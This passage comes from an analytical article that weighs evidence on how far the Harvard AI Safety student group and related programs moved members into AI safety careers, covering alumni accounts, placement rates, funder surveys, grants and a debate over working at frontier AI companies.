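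Nadeau also credits a 2022 workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area with a "major acceleration" of his career. Someone he met there offered him a teaching job at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. He then did an internship at Redwood, through which he met the person who later offered him his job at Open Philanthropy.

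Wu's interest in existential risk also predated the group. As a freshman he received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject, and joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss it. He told Bergal that students in the group later noticed him and pressed him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend REMIX, Redwood's interpretability program, the following winter.

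In 2023, according to Harvard Magazine, Bashkansky urged Wu not to settle for academia. This was probably after REMIX. If so, Wu was still undecided after a winter of training, and an argument with another member may have influenced him more.

These accounts are good evidence of how the group could affect a career. It gave students friends who took the subject seriously, introduced them to employers and pushed them to apply. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how often this happened. Bergal acknowledges that the examples are partly cherry-picked, and everyone quoted already works in the field or on efforts to build it up. Some effects may also be smaller than they sound. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety saved perhaps six months. If the effect at Harvard was similar, Wu and Kaufman would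 have reached the same jobs without the group, but later.

Some participants in the autumn 2022 retreats told the organizers they had become more likely to choose safety careers. They said this before anyone knew how their careers would turn out, so they weren't picked for their success. But *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* gives no number beyond "multiple participants" at each retreat. A follow-up with the 85 people who attended would show how many chose safety careers.

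### Students who were already interested

Before the group started, organizers spent a full semester on outreach about existential risk, handing out *The Precipice*, running reading groups and holding weekly dinners. The founders thought much of their early success came from this outreach because it gave them interested people to work with. They individually emailed students they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all joined. Some of these students might have reached the field through the dinners and reading groups even if the founders had never started a separate group.

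Davies's career is weak evidence of what the group does for its members. He told The Harvard Crimson that he came to AI safety through machine learning research. He entered the field before he created the group's programs, so they cannot have drawn him into it. Running the group probably gave him experience and contacts, but few members get to found an organization.

By autumn 2022 the organizers were recruiting more widely. They advertised through advanced computer science and mathematics courses, asked well-connected students to message their friends, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. This probably reached some students who had never worried about AI, and the group could have changed their plans more than those of its first members.

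The organizers paid special attention to participants who combined strong interest with technical skill, and put them in touch with leading professionals. The students with the best prospects therefore got the most help, so their later success doesn't show how much the help added.

### Several programs, one career

Other programs may also have influenced some of the same people's careers. *Alumni outcomes*, a page from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, lists Davies and Ezell as alumni. It also quotes a 2023 fellow who thinks it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the fellowship. Another fellow credits ERA with a big counterfactual impact on *Deep Ignorance*, the paper on filtering training data that Davies and Casper helped write.

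Such claims can all be true at once. Kaufman thinks that he probably would not have considered the field without the group, and that he would not have gotten his job at Redwood without interning there. If he is right about both, removing either one would have changed his career. Each program could be credited with that career, but adding up the two programs' successes would count him twice.

This double counting could be large across the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from a career advice nonprofit, estimates that over 1,000 people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2025. It also reports that nearly 1,000 past students of BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, now have full-time AI safety roles. If the two figures use similar definitions, BlueDot alone could claim most of the field. The guide therefore discounts BlueDot's number, crediting it with the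 equivalent of nearly 100 careers if its courses made each person about 10% more likely to join. The same discount would credit the Harvard group with the equivalent of one career for every ten placements.

Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups and runs research training, counted about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programs. It used an AI agent to search for past participants, and staff checked each result. Kairos believes it was the main route into the field for a very large share of them, but acknowledges that this is harder to establish than whether they took the jobs. Some of the 80 may also be included in a student group's own count.

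### Ten placements out of how many?

Even with an agreed list of successes, the success rate would depend on who is counted as part of the group. If ten people from the group now worked in AI safety, they would be 29% of the 35 members in March 2023, but 8% of the roughly 130 people who enrolled in the introductory fellowship in autumn 2022.

Each percentage is a placement rate only if all ten people belong to the group they are divided by. Anyone who joined in 2024 was not among the 35 members or the 130 fellows. Calculating a real rate would require counting how many of the people who enrolled in autumn 2022 worked in the field by a fixed date.

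That rate would still need to be compared with the rate among the roughly 100 people who applied that autumn but did not enroll. If ten of the 130 fellows and five of the other 100 later worked in AI safety, the rates would be about 8% and 5%. At the lower rate, six or seven of the fellows would have entered the field anyway, so the fellowship would account for three or four careers. Even this might overstate its effect, since the organizers presumably accepted the stronger applicants.

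Georgia Tech's student group has published fuller figures. It placed more than 15 members in 2025–26, including in paid fellowships as well as full-time jobs, and called it an outlier year. Over the two semesters, it accepted about 169 people into its courses and had 50 to 100 active members. Fifteen placements would be 9% of the people accepted, or 15% to 30% of the active members. The Harvard group has no comparable figure because it displays employers' logos without a count.

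The Georgia Tech organizers also said that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or was likely to stay in the field, had shown an early interest in AI safety. This is consistent with a selection effect, but early interest may not have been enough alone. One student came to a dinner, became an organizer within about a week, and is now chief of staff at METR. By contrast, of about 40 people who joined a demanding self-study program with little personal contact, only two still work with the group. The organizers concluded that they should spend more time talking individually with promising students, which is similar to what Wu says helped him at Harvard.

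### Surveys and a cost estimate

Funder surveys cover far more people than the interviews. In 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked each for the four most important influences on their career. 25% of respondents named a university group, the most common answer, and 20% named 80,000 Hours. The answers mainly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when many students came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Harvard group did not exist for most of that period.

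The 25% is the share of people in or near the field who credit a university group. The share of group members who enter the field could be far lower. Bergal also warns that the funder found some respondents through the organizations it was assessing, and that people may have thought of funded programs because the funder was asking.

An older survey, run in 2020 by the funder Open Philanthropy, is mostly of historical interest because it predates the Harvard group, but it examined the counterfactual more carefully. It asked respondents what had raised their likely impact above that of siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and then whether something else would have had the same effect. Respondents named 867 top factors, about half of which clearly related to effective altruism and similar communities. The others ranged from supportive families to a naturally open mind. The answers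 were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a July 2023 model built for the Center for AI Safety, estimates the value of a hypothetical student group like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. It measures value in years of work by an average research scientist on a topic about as relevant to safety as making models hard to fool. The model estimates how many such years a program's participants will produce, then subtracts the number they would have produced without the program.

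The simplest example in the post has ten students, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total, if none of their research would have been relevant to safety without the program. If half the students would have done the same work anyway, the benefit falls to 5.8 years.

In the full model, the student group produced 50 research years on a budget of $350,000, or about 140 per million dollars. Directly paying an exceptionally productive scientist for a year produced 170 per million. But the modelers described most of their assumptions as first guesses, and found that plausible disagreements about which research matters could change the results a thousandfold. The model also assumes what the group's members would have done otherwise, which is the main question about the Harvard group.

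### The funder's money and staff

Open Philanthropy recommended at least four grants to CBAI that paid wholly or partly for the Harvard group.

| Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $151,678 | Probably March 2023 | An office for the group | Open Philanthropy |
| $387,741 | Undated | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including the Harvard and MIT groups | Open Philanthropy |
| $550,000 | November 2023 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
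| $1,170,000 | October 2024 | Operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups | Good Ventures |

The four grants add up to about $2.26 million. A fifth grant, of $140,000 in May 2025, paid for a conference that members ran with the Berkman Klein Center, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that lists the funder's grants. If all of the $2.26 million had gone to the Harvard group and produced ten new careers, each would have cost $226,000. If eight of the ten people would have entered the field anyway, the cost would be $1.13 million for each of the other two. Both figures would be lower by whatever share of the money went to MIT.

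Much of the evidence that the money worked also comes from the funder. It ran both surveys, and it employs Nadeau and Bergal, who published the alumni's accounts. Trevor Levin, who organized the group's 2022 retreats and endorsed Bergal's post, was also working there by March 2026. 80,000 Hours names the Harvard group as an example of one that can "drastically increase" the number of students entering the field, but it cites the funder's survey, receives money from the funder, and thanks Bergal for comments. These sources don't independently confirm that the grants worked, though a funder has good reason to find out whether they did.

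Open Philanthropy has since stepped back from supporting most university groups directly and handed that work to Kairos, saying it still considered student organizers' work extremely impactful. In September 2026 Kairos announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so much of the money still comes from the same funder.

### Whether a job at an AI company counts

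In 2022 the group's founders warned that students who learned about AI through the group might go on to do research that led to harmful systems, and that speeding up the arrival of very capable AI would carry serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest known employers of the group's alumni, so how one judges the group's record depends partly on whether those jobs reduce the danger or add to it.

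Open Philanthropy wanted to build a pipeline of young people who would join top AI companies and push for change from the inside, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). At the time, it offered undergraduate leaders of student groups as much as $80,000 a year. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) similarly argues that some roles at these companies may be among the best for reducing risk, because much of the important safety, governance and security work happens there.

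There may also be few people doing that work. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If so, each new safety researcher is a noticeable addition, though such a small minority may have little say in what a company builds.

Joe Rogero doubts that junior staff can do much even as whistleblowers. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, he argues that companies will reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers, that an employee can raise the alarm only once, and that the warning signs would have to be clear. A recent graduate would be unlikely to have access to the most sensitive information.

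Another objection is that safety work can speed up AI. Under Kairos's funding announcement, one commenter asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. Another replied that safety is more neglected than work on making AI more capable, so a program that trains one researcher of each kind probably still does good. With 9,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each would improve the ratio from 9:1 to about 6:1, but it would also add 500 people to the capability work the founders worried about. The first commenter was not persuaded. Suppose, they wrote, that the current pace of AI progress requires nine capability researchers for every safety researcher. If a shortage of safety researchers is what limits progress, training equal numbers of both would let companies move faster. The two commenters disagree about whether the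 balance between the two kinds of research matters more than the overall speed.

Some of the alumni's work addresses problems that matter for safety, but solving them would also make OpenAI's products easier to sell. Wu's team at OpenAI trains models to follow instructions more reliably, and Zhang helped explain why models invent facts.

Critics outside AI safety object to the field's priorities. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and other AI ethicists told the Anchorage Daily News that the safety movement draws attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, a 2026 post, likewise argues for putting some resources into present harms, and suggests that AI companies benefit when people focus on extinction instead. On this view, it would be a loss if the group persuaded a student to leave work on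 algorithmic discrimination for a safety team at OpenAI.

For those who accept the founders' priorities, the type of job matters more than the employer. On the group's home page, a member who went to OpenAI to make its models more powerful would appear under the same logo as Wu, who took a safety or alignment job. Marks and Zhang also took such jobs, as did Bashkansky, who has since left OpenAI. Less is known about the hundreds of people who took only the introductory courses.
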